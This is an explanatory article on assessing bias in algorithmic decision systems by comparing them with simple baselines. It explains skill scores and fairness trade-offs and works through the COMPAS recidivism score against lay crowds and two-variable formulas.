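# Bias risk assessment for AI decision systems: testing a model against a simple baseline

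## What a baseline is, and what it means to beat one

Organisations use statistical models to decide which benefit claims to investigate, which defendants to release before trial, whom to interview for a job, which pupils need help and who may borrow money. A bias risk assessment checks whether such a system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, or gives one group less of something good. If an organisation switched its model off, it would still have to decide somehow, by a caseworker's judgement, a points list or a lottery, and that method would make its own mistakes, also spread unevenly across groups. An assessment can therefore compare the model with a simple alternative to see which predicts or decides better and which treats groups more equally.

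A decision system is a model together with the threshold, rules and people that turn its output into a decision about a person. A baseline is a simpler or existing way of deciding, which an assessor compares with the system on the same cases.

### From a score to a decision

A model of this kind gives each person a score, usually an estimated probability or a number of points that stands for one. The score doesn't determine a decision until somebody sets a threshold. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) describes this step for scores that predict reoffending, where everyone above the cutoff is classed as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. If the cutoff is 0.30, a claimant who scores 0.31 is treated the same as one who scores 0.90.

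Sometimes an office sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a needless investigation. Very often, the threshold depends on capacity. If an office can investigate only 150 of 1,000 claims, it takes the 150 with the highest scores, and the 150th-highest score becomes the threshold. The office may therefore investigate a claim that scores 0.31 in a month with few suspicious claims but not in a month with many. A method can also catch more cases just by flagging more people, so a fair comparison between methods holds the number of flags fixed.

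Thresholds vary widely in practice. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which reviews the risk scores American courts use, cites a finding that the predicted probability of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Local authorities choose many of these cutoffs. In most places judges can ignore the recommendation, though Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically. The same score can therefore be used in two very different decision systems, and a finding about the score may not hold for the decisions.

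### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims contain a serious error, including 60 of the 150 claims the office investigates. A confusion matrix shows the four possible results.

| | Error in the claim | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Most of the usual measures are fractions from this table. The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here 10%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, here 60 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 87%. The selection rate is the share of people the system flags, here 15%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome that the system misses, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Precision is the share of flags that were right, here 60 of 150, also 40%.

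Two further measures are easy to mix up, since both count the 90 people whom the office investigated but who did not have the outcome. The false positive rate divides them by everyone without the outcome: 90 of 900, or 10%. The false discovery rate divides them by everyone flagged: 90 of 150, or 60%. An honest claimant has most reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of an unwarranted investigation, while an investigator opening the next file has more use for the false discovery rate. Weather forecasters give the two measures even more confusing names, the false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio. In an invented year of rain forecasts, from an online guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, 38 false alarms make up 15% of the dry days but 32% of the days with a forecast of rain.

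All of these measures except the base rate change when the threshold moves, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ordering. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, halving every score would leave it unchanged. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that 31% of people with a score of 0.31 have the outcome. AUC also increases with correct ordering anywhere in the ranking, including among the 850 claims that the office will never open.

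A disparity is the difference or ratio between two groups on a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because a system can have a wide gap on one measure and none on another. A common version in employment is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

### Why accuracy misleads

The office in the example was right 87% of the time. It would have been right 90% of the time if it had investigated nobody. A constant baseline is a rule that gives everyone the same prediction, such as the average or the most common outcome. When an outcome is rare, a baseline that predicts it for nobody is always highly accurate. Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* gives the example of violent crime. If 1% of people will commit a violent crime, a model that predicts nobody will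 is 99% accurate but identifies none of them.

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct but less accurate than a simple baseline. Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. Finley had forecast 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and had missed another 23. He therefore made 95 errors, while always forecasting "no tornado" would have made 51.

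Finley's forecasts still had some value, because he predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes and the constant forecast predicts none. That same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure, the share of tornadoes predicted minus the share of tornado-free cases with a false alarm. Finley scores 0.52 on that measure and the constant forecast scores zero. Accuracy gives a false alarm and a missed tornado equal weight, though few people living in a tornado's path would consider them equally bad.

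### Skill

Gilbert used the word "skill" for what remained of a forecaster's success after subtracting the hits that chance would supply. In its general modern form, skill measures how much better a model predicts than a stated baseline:

skill = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means no errors, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative number means that the baseline was better. Finley made 95 errors and the constant forecast made 51, so his skill against that baseline is −0.86. Someone issuing the same number of warnings at random would have made about 147 errors, and against that baseline Finley's skill is 0.36. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives this as a 36% improvement over chance. Finley's forecasts are the same in both calculations, so a statement of skill is incomplete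 without the baseline.

For models that output probabilities, the usual measure of error is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. With the same base rate of 10%, a constant baseline that gives everyone a probability of 0.10 has a squared error of 0.81 for each person with the outcome and 0.01 for each person without it. The average is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If a model's Brier score on the same people is 0.081, its skill is 1 − 0.081/0.09 = 0.10, meaning that its error is 10% lower than the baseline's.

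R² is skill measured against a prediction of the mean. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines R² this way but uses "skill" to mean the R² of a complex model minus the R² of a simple one. The two definitions of skill give similar results in the example above. Suppose that a formula with a single variable has a Brier score of 0.0828. Its R² is 0.08 and the model's is 0.10, so the difference is 0.02. The ratio formula, with the one-variable formula as baseline, gives 1 − 0.081/0.0828, also about 0.02. One variable was enough to get four fifths of the model's advantage over the constant.

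A skill of 0.10 is better than it looks. If the office in the first example gave its 150 flagged claims a probability of 0.40 and the rest a probability of just under 0.05, matching what it found, its Brier skill against the constant would be only about 0.18. Yet it finds 60 faulty claims where 150 random picks would find 15. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* raises the related objection that the formula measures progress towards a perfect forecast, which no forecaster can achieve when chance plays a part in the outcome. A low skill may therefore reflect an unpredictable outcome rather than a badly built model, but that does not make the gain any larger for the organisation that is thinking of relying on the model.

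### The kinds of baseline

Each kind of baseline tests something different, so a model can beat one and lose to another. The constant baseline is the easiest to beat. Beating it shows that the data contain some information about the outcome, which is rarely in doubt, but losing to it on a suitable measure is strong evidence against the model.

Random selection is a suitable baseline for decisions with a capacity limit. Comparing the office's 60 finds with the 15 from random selection shows how much targeting adds for the same amount of work. Random selection also gives every group the same selection rate and the same false positive rate, apart from luck, so it is a useful reference point for studying bias in a targeted system.

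Comparing a model with a formula that uses only a few variables shows whether the model's added complexity improves its predictions. Weather forecasters have long used a similarly simple baseline called "persistence", which predicts that tomorrow will be like today. In other fields, the baseline might be a regression on two or three facts already in the file. Such a formula is inexpensive, and a person can check it by hand and dispute it. The forecast verification guide says that random chance is usually not the best standard in meteorology, and recommends persistence or the long-run average instead. For decisions about people, the few-variable formula should likewise be the standard, because an organisation could adopt it.

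When an organisation is about to replace a human process, that process is the most important baseline and usually the hardest to measure. Caseworkers may have kept poor records, and in some settings outcomes are known only for people who received a certain decision, such as defendants whom a judge released.

A baseline can also be another model. If the two models predict about equally well, the next step is to compare their disparities. A less discriminatory alternative is a model or procedure that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity, and its existence makes choosing the other model harder to justify.

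The alternative a model is compared with need not predict anything. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, civil society groups and research laboratories, distinguishes four standards for judging risk tools in criminal justice: absolute fairness, the best fairness possible with the available data, improvement on current human practice, and improvement on other possible reforms. It finds that the first two give ambiguous results because defensible definitions of fairness conflict. It accepts comparison with current practice where law or politics leaves no other choice. Its members widely preferred comparison with other reforms. If defendants miss court dates because they have no transport or childcare, for example, a score predicting who will miss court should be compared with paying bus fares or sending text message reminders. This preference seems right in principle, but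 following it requires more evidence than most organisations have, because somebody must have tried the reform and measured the result.

A comparison with any baseline needs suitable test cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a test score supports a claim about future performance if the test cases played no part in building the model, are independent draws from the population in question, and are numerous enough. Even then, the score is specific to one dataset and one prediction problem. Simple rules tend to be less affected when these conditions aren't met, because a model with hundreds of variables has many more ways to fit chance patterns in its training data than a rule with two.

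### Formulas against experts

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) traces the comparison of formulas with human judgement to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess chose 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, scored each 0 or 1, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

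He then compared a formula using a cutoff of ten factors with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using records of 1,000 men. When predicting that a man was unlikely to violate parole, the psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the formula 86%. When predicting that a man was likely to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the formula 51%. So the formula roughly tied with the better psychiatrist on each count. The tie is more impressive than it looks, because the formula classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

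The psychologist Paul Meehl collected such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* and concluded that statistical rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often better. Later reviews support this. As Recht reports, a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 predictions. Statistical rules were clearly ahead in 46%, the two were within about five percentage points in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in under 6%. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the statistical rule and 10% the clinician. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, added in 1979 that even a crude formula, which gives sensibly chosen variables equal weights instead of fitting the weights statistically, could out-predict expert judges.

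Recht's explanation is that the contest is "rigged" by its scoring. If everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average success, and the future resembles the past, then the best possible prediction for a person is the rate of the outcome among people with the same recorded data. A statistical rule estimates that rate. Meehl's own counterexample was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A human notices the broken leg, but the table of past Fridays does not include it. Meehl replied that one can count how often such hunches come true, and that if a clinician's hunches are right less often than the table, they are best ignored. Recht stresses that the result is limited to questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine can read, and that formulas become less accurate as populations change.

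If adding up a few ones and zeros matches or beats most experts, a complex model may beat caseworkers only because it applies a formula consistently. Comparing the model with a simple formula is the only way to measure what its complexity adds.

### A principle in two parts

A complex model costs money, is hard to explain to the person it affects, and can fail in ways that nobody notices for months. An organisation may accept these drawbacks in return for better decisions, but the model offers no such benefit if a simple rule, such as a two-variable formula, produces equally good ones.

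The other half of the principle is that a system's disparity means little until it is compared with the disparity the alternative would produce. A model that wrongly flags 12% of one group and 8% of another has a gap of four percentage points. That is an improvement if the caseworkers who made the decisions before had a gap of ten, but a step back if a points list would have a gap of one. Bao and colleagues, quoting an earlier work, ask whether risk tools lead to more disparate outcomes than the status quo or other workable options.

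Neither half implies the other, so an assessment has to test both. For example, suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. A model flags 800 people in total, with a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in each group. The baseline is a lottery that also flags 800 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
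| Rightly flagged by the model | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged by the model | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate, model | 40% | 17% |
| False positive rate, lottery | 40% | 40% |

The model clearly beats the lottery, with 480 of its 800 flags correct against an expected 320. But it also creates a 23-point gap between the groups' false positive rates, where the lottery has none. The comparison shows how that gap arose, which the gap alone would not. People in group A without the outcome are, on average, exactly as likely to be wrongly flagged as under the lottery, while the rate for group B has fallen. Some people will find that acceptable, and others will object that group A got none of this benefit.

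Conversely, an organisation that replaced prejudiced caseworkers with a lottery might narrow a disparity while predicting less accurately than the caseworkers did.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The 40% and 17% are no accident of the example. Chouldechova shows that they follow from an identity that holds for any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged. Write p for a group's base rate:

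false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The identity follows from counting. If p is the base rate, the people correctly flagged make up a share p × (1 − miss rate) of the group. For each of them, (1 − precision) ÷ precision people are wrongly flagged. Multiplying these two quantities gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − p, the share without the outcome, gives the false positive rate. With a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% at a base rate of 50%, and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17%, at a base rate of 30%.

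If two groups have different base rates, a system with equal precision and equal miss rates must have unequal false positive rates, unless it predicts perfectly. This explains much of the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in which critics pointed to error rates and defenders to what a given score meant in each racial group. Requiring equal selection rates doesn't avoid the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem (2026)* cites a proof that any two of three requirements conflict when base rates differ: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and calibration, where people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome 30% of the time whichever group they belong to. In the example, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6.

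*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how much a more accurate model eases the conflict when its scores are calibrated over the population as a whole. The paper takes a weighted sum of three kinds of unfairness: miscalibration within groups, the difference in average score between groups among people with the outcome, and the same difference among people without it. This sum equals the model's mean squared error (the Brier score, for yes-or-no outcomes) multiplied by a term for how unevenly the groups divide between people with and without the outcome. Cutting the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.081 therefore cuts the sum by a tenth.

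Total unfairness can shrink while one of its components grows. A constant baseline gives everyone the same score, so average scores don't differ between groups. All of its unfairness is miscalibration, because it overstates one group's risk and understates the other's. A model with some skill reduces the total but usually introduces a difference between the groups' scores among people without the outcome, which a critic of false positives will measure. The components can also be positive or negative and cancel out, so a small total doesn't prove that each component is small.

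These results are exact, but they apply only to exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction (2025)* describes a study of 18 real datasets in which many models were approximately fair on several measures at once when small gaps were allowed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior (2026)* cites another approach, which keeps the scores calibrated and equalises error rates in the decisions based on them. One crude method is to give each group its own threshold. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)*, again with base rates of 50% and 30%, lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the other group's. This wrongly flags more people in that group without reducing the number wrongly flagged in the other.

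The identity also takes base rates as given. When the recorded outcome is an arrest, a difference in base rates may partly reflect where police patrol. Partnership on AI gives the example of marijuana possession, for which Black Americans are much more likely to be arrested than white Americans despite similar rates of use.

No system can satisfy every measure, so someone has to choose one based on how mistakes affect people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. For detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, it suggests equal false positive rates. An assessor who chooses the measure before seeing the results, and applies it to the baseline too, cannot pick whichever one makes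 the favoured system look best.

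## COMPAS: a commercial risk score against two variables and against lay people

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that American courts use before trial and at sentencing. Its critics and defenders first argued about whether it treats black and white defendants equally. Researchers later asked whether a much simpler method would predict reoffending just as well, and whether it would treat the two groups any better.

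COMPAS dates from the 1990s and belongs to Equivant, formerly Northpointe. As *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes it, defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest, such as whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model then predicts reoffending in general and another predicts violent reoffending. Each produces a score from 1 to 10, labelled low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). Equivant keeps the exact calculation secret. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that the company's documentation describes a weighted sum of the defendant's age, the age at first arrest and several subscales, each of which condenses a group of answers into one number.

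### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

In 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's journalists matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They counted a person as a reoffender if the records showed a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They treated both medium and high scores as flags. The table gives results for the two largest groups among the 7,214 defendants in this comparison, with base rates and accuracy calculated from ProPublica's counts.

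| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had failed to flag white defendants far more often than black defendants. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate for black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants.

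Northpointe replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups. The precision figures broadly support this, since about six in ten flagged defendants in each group reoffended. In a separate rejoinder, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also attributed ProPublica's conclusion to faulty statistics.

Both sides had their numbers right, but the two standards conflicted because the groups had unequal base rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for black defendants as for white defendants, its false positive rate for black defendants would still have been 38%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates. The rest is the net effect of a lower miss rate and slightly higher precision for black defendants.

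Northpointe's defence is weaker for sex than for race. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high-risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the risk from women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

ProPublica compared COMPAS's results across groups and did not compare COMPAS with another method, but its counts allow a comparison with the constant baseline. COMPAS classified 65% of the 7,214 defendants correctly, and a rule that predicted no reoffending for anyone would have classified 55% correctly. COMPAS made 2,498 errors and the rule would have made 3,251, which gives COMPAS a skill of 0.23. COMPAS therefore improves on the constant baseline, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement a simpler method could achieve, or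 with what disparity.

### Errors in the Broward County data

Nearly every later study of COMPAS in this section uses ProPublica's data, which have several known faults. Some records contained a wrong name or date of birth, so ProPublica linked some scores to the wrong criminal history. It checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. At that rate, about 270 of the 7,214 defendants would have a wrong history or outcome.

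The sample also contains too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica applied the two-year limit correctly to people who had not reoffended but not to people who had. This barely changes the false positive and miss rates, since each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it makes the base rate and the precision too high. Each percentage point of excess in the base rate also lowers the measured accuracy of the constant baseline by a point, so COMPAS's true margin over that baseline is smaller than the ten points above.

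Rudin and colleagues point out that some people with long criminal records had low scores. A typing error, a missing record or the formula itself could explain this, and nobody outside the company can tell which. They also dispute ProPublica's claim that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants with a similar age, sex, record and later offending. That figure came from a regression that sorted ages into three bands.

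To isolate the role of age, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which usually belonged to someone with no earlier record. According to the documentation, these points should form a straight line, but the lowest score falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from then to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Once they subtracted this curve, the rest of the score did not necessarily depend on race. Their reconstruction rests on assumptions that only Equivant could confirm. It also does not change the false positive rates, because those come from simple counts and not from the regression.

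Researchers tested all the methods on the same faulty records of Broward defendants, so comparisons between the methods are more reliable than the absolute figures.

### Twenty strangers

Participants in the debate over ProPublica's findings assumed that COMPAS predicted better than people do. Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth College, "couldn't find any research proving that", according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). She and the computer scientist Hany Farid decided to test the assumption.

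Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, randomly selected 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's data and wrote a short description of each. Each description gave seven facts: age, sex, the charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of earlier adult crimes, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. They recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Participants earned a dollar each, plus another five if they were right more than 65% of the time.

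On average, participants were right about 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, re-analysed the answers and found that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. Dressel and Farid also took a majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant, and it was right 67% of the time. With 1,000 cases, chance alone can easily move an accuracy figure by three points, so the majority vote and COMPAS effectively tied. In a second round, participants also learned each defendant's race, and the majority vote was right 66.5% of the time.

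The crowd and COMPAS were equally accurate but often made different predictions. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that they agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. Combining that figure with the two accuracy rates shows that both were right about 507 people and both wrong about 185. They disagreed about the other 308, so a court that replaced one method with the other would keep its accuracy but reverse its prediction for almost a third of defendants.

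PBS's *criminal sentencing algorithm no more accurate than random people on the internet* gives error rates by race for the same 1,000 defendants. The rates show a similar pattern for COMPAS and the crowd, although the crowd did not know any defendant's race.

| | COMPAS | Majority of 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, black defendants | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 25.4% | 27.2% |
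| Miss rate, black defendants | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Miss rate, white defendants | 47.9% | 40.3% |

The gap in false positive rates is 15 points for COMPAS and 10 for the crowd. Each rate is based on only a few hundred people, so the difference may be due to chance, and the table is not evidence that people are less biased than COMPAS. Dressel and Farid concluded only that COMPAS was no fairer than the crowd.

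### Two variables

Dressel and Farid also tried logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of variables into a probability. Using the same seven facts as the participants, it was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (2019). With only two of those facts, age and the number of previous convictions, it was still right about 67% of the time.

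The two-variable formula also made almost the same pattern of errors as COMPAS, with more false positives among black defendants and more misses among white defendants. Since the formula does not use race, the gap has to come from the two variables and the outcome. In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel attributes it to black Americans being more likely to have earlier crimes on their record. A formula that counts those crimes therefore flags more black defendants, including more of those who will not be rearrested. She also points out in Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* that black people are more likely to be arrested and convicted for the same crime, which affects both the record and the outcome.

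If a court switched from COMPAS to the formula, the gap ProPublica found would stay about the same. Anyone who finds that gap unacceptable therefore objects to predicting rearrest from age and criminal record at this threshold, whichever product the court uses.

The formula had an advantage over COMPAS because Dressel and Farid fitted it to defendants from Broward County and tested it on others from the same county, whereas Northpointe built COMPAS for use across the country. But any county with a few years of records has the same advantage, so this is the right comparison for a county deciding whether to buy a score.

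### Even simpler rules

Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University has worked on models that, unlike a regression, don't require anyone to multiply and add. They include rule lists, which are short chains of if-then statements that end in a prediction. Rudin and colleagues cite studies on several datasets, including the one from Broward County, in which such models were as accurate as complex machine learning models. The models use age and counts of past crimes, and a judge could memorise some of them.

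Later work from the same group, *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020), tested this more widely, with six types of crime and two lengths of follow-up. Several interpretable models were as accurate as the complex ones and outperformed both COMPAS and the Arnold PSA, a short checklist for pretrial decisions. Some fit into a simple table. The results also suggested training a separate model for each place, which counts against both a single national score and copying Broward County's rule elsewhere.

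*Recidivism*, a teaching blog post, used an automatic method to find the best one-variable rule in the Broward data. The rule predicts that anyone with more than two previous offences will reoffend and that nobody else will. It was right in 65.7% of cases that the method had not used to find it, which is again level with COMPAS.

Using a simpler model does not remove the disparity. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. *Bias and fairness evaluation of predictive models of recidivism* (2026), a recent comparison in a student journal, found higher false positive rates for black defendants in every model tested. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most accurate, but logistic regression had more consistent error rates across groups.

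In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) studied defendants in Broward County from 2013 to 2016 and found that adding data about their neighbourhoods hardly improved predictions but substantially widened the gaps in false positive rates by race and economic status. An assessor who tested only the full model would see wide gaps but would not know that a model without the neighbourhood data could achieve most of the same accuracy with narrower ones. Fitting the model with and without each group of variables would reveal this and takes little extra work.

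### Probabilities instead of yes or no

The crowd and the formulas tie partly because their predictions are scored only as right or wrong. Bansak compared the predictions as probabilities, using the share of the 20 participants who predicted a new crime as the crowd's estimate. If 15 of the 20 said yes, the estimate was 75%. He then grouped defendants with similar estimates and checked how many in each group had reoffended.

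The crowd did clearly worse on this test than a logistic regression with the same seven facts. The crowd's estimates were too extreme, because participants who read the same few facts tended to reach the same conclusion, and near-unanimous votes were much less reliable than they looked. The crowd's Brier score was 0.240. According to a later study of the same 1,000 defendants, 48% reoffended, so a constant baseline that gave each defendant a probability of 0.48 would score about 0.250. The crowd's skill against that baseline is only about 0.04, even though its majority vote was right two thirds of the time.

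Bansak acknowledges that Dressel and Farid never offered the vote shares as probabilities. He argues that courts have reason to want probabilities, because detention and supervision orders call for different thresholds and a majority vote supplies only one. The criticism applies to the crowd and not to simple formulas. His more complex model, based on boosted decision trees, was only slightly better calibrated than the regression. He also did not set out to defend COMPAS.

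### Rare outcomes and missing feedback

Dressel and Farid's participants worked in favourable conditions. They saw only a few relevant facts, they learned the outcome after each answer, and about half of the defendants had reoffended, so yes and no were about equally likely to be right. Lin, Jung and colleagues changed each of these conditions to test its effect in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020).

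Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people on Mechanical Turk, who each judged 50 defendants. Participants chose one of 30 probabilities instead of answering yes or no, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a prediction of reoffending. Payment depended on the Brier score, which rewards people for giving the probability they believe. The researchers decided at random who would receive feedback.

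Two of the four datasets covered the same 1,000 Broward County defendants; one recorded any rearrest and the other only violent rearrest. The other two came from a midwestern and a southwestern state that used a different commercial tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). For those, some participants saw only age, sex and past arrests, while others saw ten risk factors from the LSI-R, such as employment, friends and drug use.

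Lin and colleagues replicated the original result under the original conditions. Participants were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own logistic regression.

For violent rearrest, which had a base rate of 11%, COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for participants who got feedback and 60% for those who didn't. Lin and colleagues repeatedly told every participant how rare violent rearrest was, but people kept overestimating the risk until feedback showed them how often they were wrong.

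COMPAS's 89% accuracy only matches that of the constant baseline, which predicts no violent rearrest for anyone. Few people have a probability of violent rearrest above 50%, so a sensible model flags almost no one. ProPublica's counts for the same violence score show how much the threshold matters. With medium and high scores as flags, COMPAS was right about only 70% of defendants, well below the constant baseline. Yet those flags carried some information that neither accuracy figure reflects, since 20% of flagged defendants committed a violent offence, compared with 11% of all defendants.

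Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well each method ranked people. They supposed that an agency could supervise only half of its caseload, and calculated what share of the eventual reoffenders were in the half that each method rated riskiest. Picking at random would find 50% of them. In the southwestern dataset, where 9% of 1,954 people on probation (about 176) went back to prison or jail, participants who had read the fuller descriptions and received no feedback found 58%. The LSI-R found 74%, and a regression using the same facts as the participants found 80%.

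The gap was smaller in the midwestern dataset, where 29% of people were rearrested. There, the half that participants ranked riskiest contained 57% of reoffenders, compared with 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression. With only the short descriptions, people ranked defendants about as well as the formulas did. Unlike the regression, they failed to use the extra facts in the longer descriptions, though these descriptions did not confuse them.

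These results restore support for the older finding that formulas usually match or beat human judgement. They give less support to the commercial tools, because the regression did at least as well as COMPAS or the LSI-R in each of these comparisons. They also show that giving a model ten more facts can be useful. In the LSI-R datasets, the extra information improved the regression's ranking but hardly changed its accuracy, so an assessor who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that a few variables were enough. Two variables were enough to predict any rearrest in Broward County, but they may not be enough for another outcome or in another place.

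The fairness of the human baseline also depends on how researchers set up the test. In *The Role of In-Group Bias and Balanced Data* (2021), each participant saw equal numbers of black and white defendants, half the defendants had reoffended, and nobody received feedback. Participants were less accurate than in earlier surveys, but their error rates were much more equal across races. Both black and white participants slightly favoured defendants of their own race. Feedback in the earlier surveys may have made people more accurate by teaching them patterns in the arrest data that also widen the racial gap in error rates. Because the study also changed the mix of cases, it cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of that change.

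### Objections from court staff and from Equivant

Some specialists in risk assessment thought that Dressel and Farid's comparison was unfair. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, published in September 2018. Four of its eight authors worked for the Administrative Office of the United States Courts, and all eight stated that they had no ties to the vendor.

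Their main complaint was that the participants had an unfair advantage. Each description gave only seven relevant facts, which amounts to a checklist, and earlier research had shown that people predict better with a checklist. A real case file also contains victims' statements, family circumstances, health problems and much else that may be irrelevant or misleading. The feedback also trained participants as they went along, and Dressel and Farid never tested them afterwards on new cases without it. Lin and colleagues' results largely support this criticism for rare outcomes. For any rearrest in Broward County, however, participants did only two points worse without feedback, so training explains little of the original tie with COMPAS.

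Holsinger and colleagues also doubted that the participants were lay people. The task was titled "Predicting Crime", which might have attracted people with some background in the subject, and the five-dollar bonus gave participants a reason to look up what predicts reoffending. This is possible, but a quick search would have told them that age, sex and criminal record matter, which is most of what the formula uses. If an untrained person can match COMPAS after a few minutes of reading, that does little to support using COMPAS.

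Holsinger and colleagues also noted that COMPAS had beaten individual participants by a statistically significant margin, and that only the pooled votes had matched it. This is correct, and it matters in practice because a bail decision is made by one judge, not twenty. But it doesn't address the two-variable formula, which doesn't rely on pooled votes. On that comparison, they dismissed differences of 0.02 in AUC between risk tools as "minutiae". If such differences don't matter, a court may as well use the formula, which is free and which a defendant can check.

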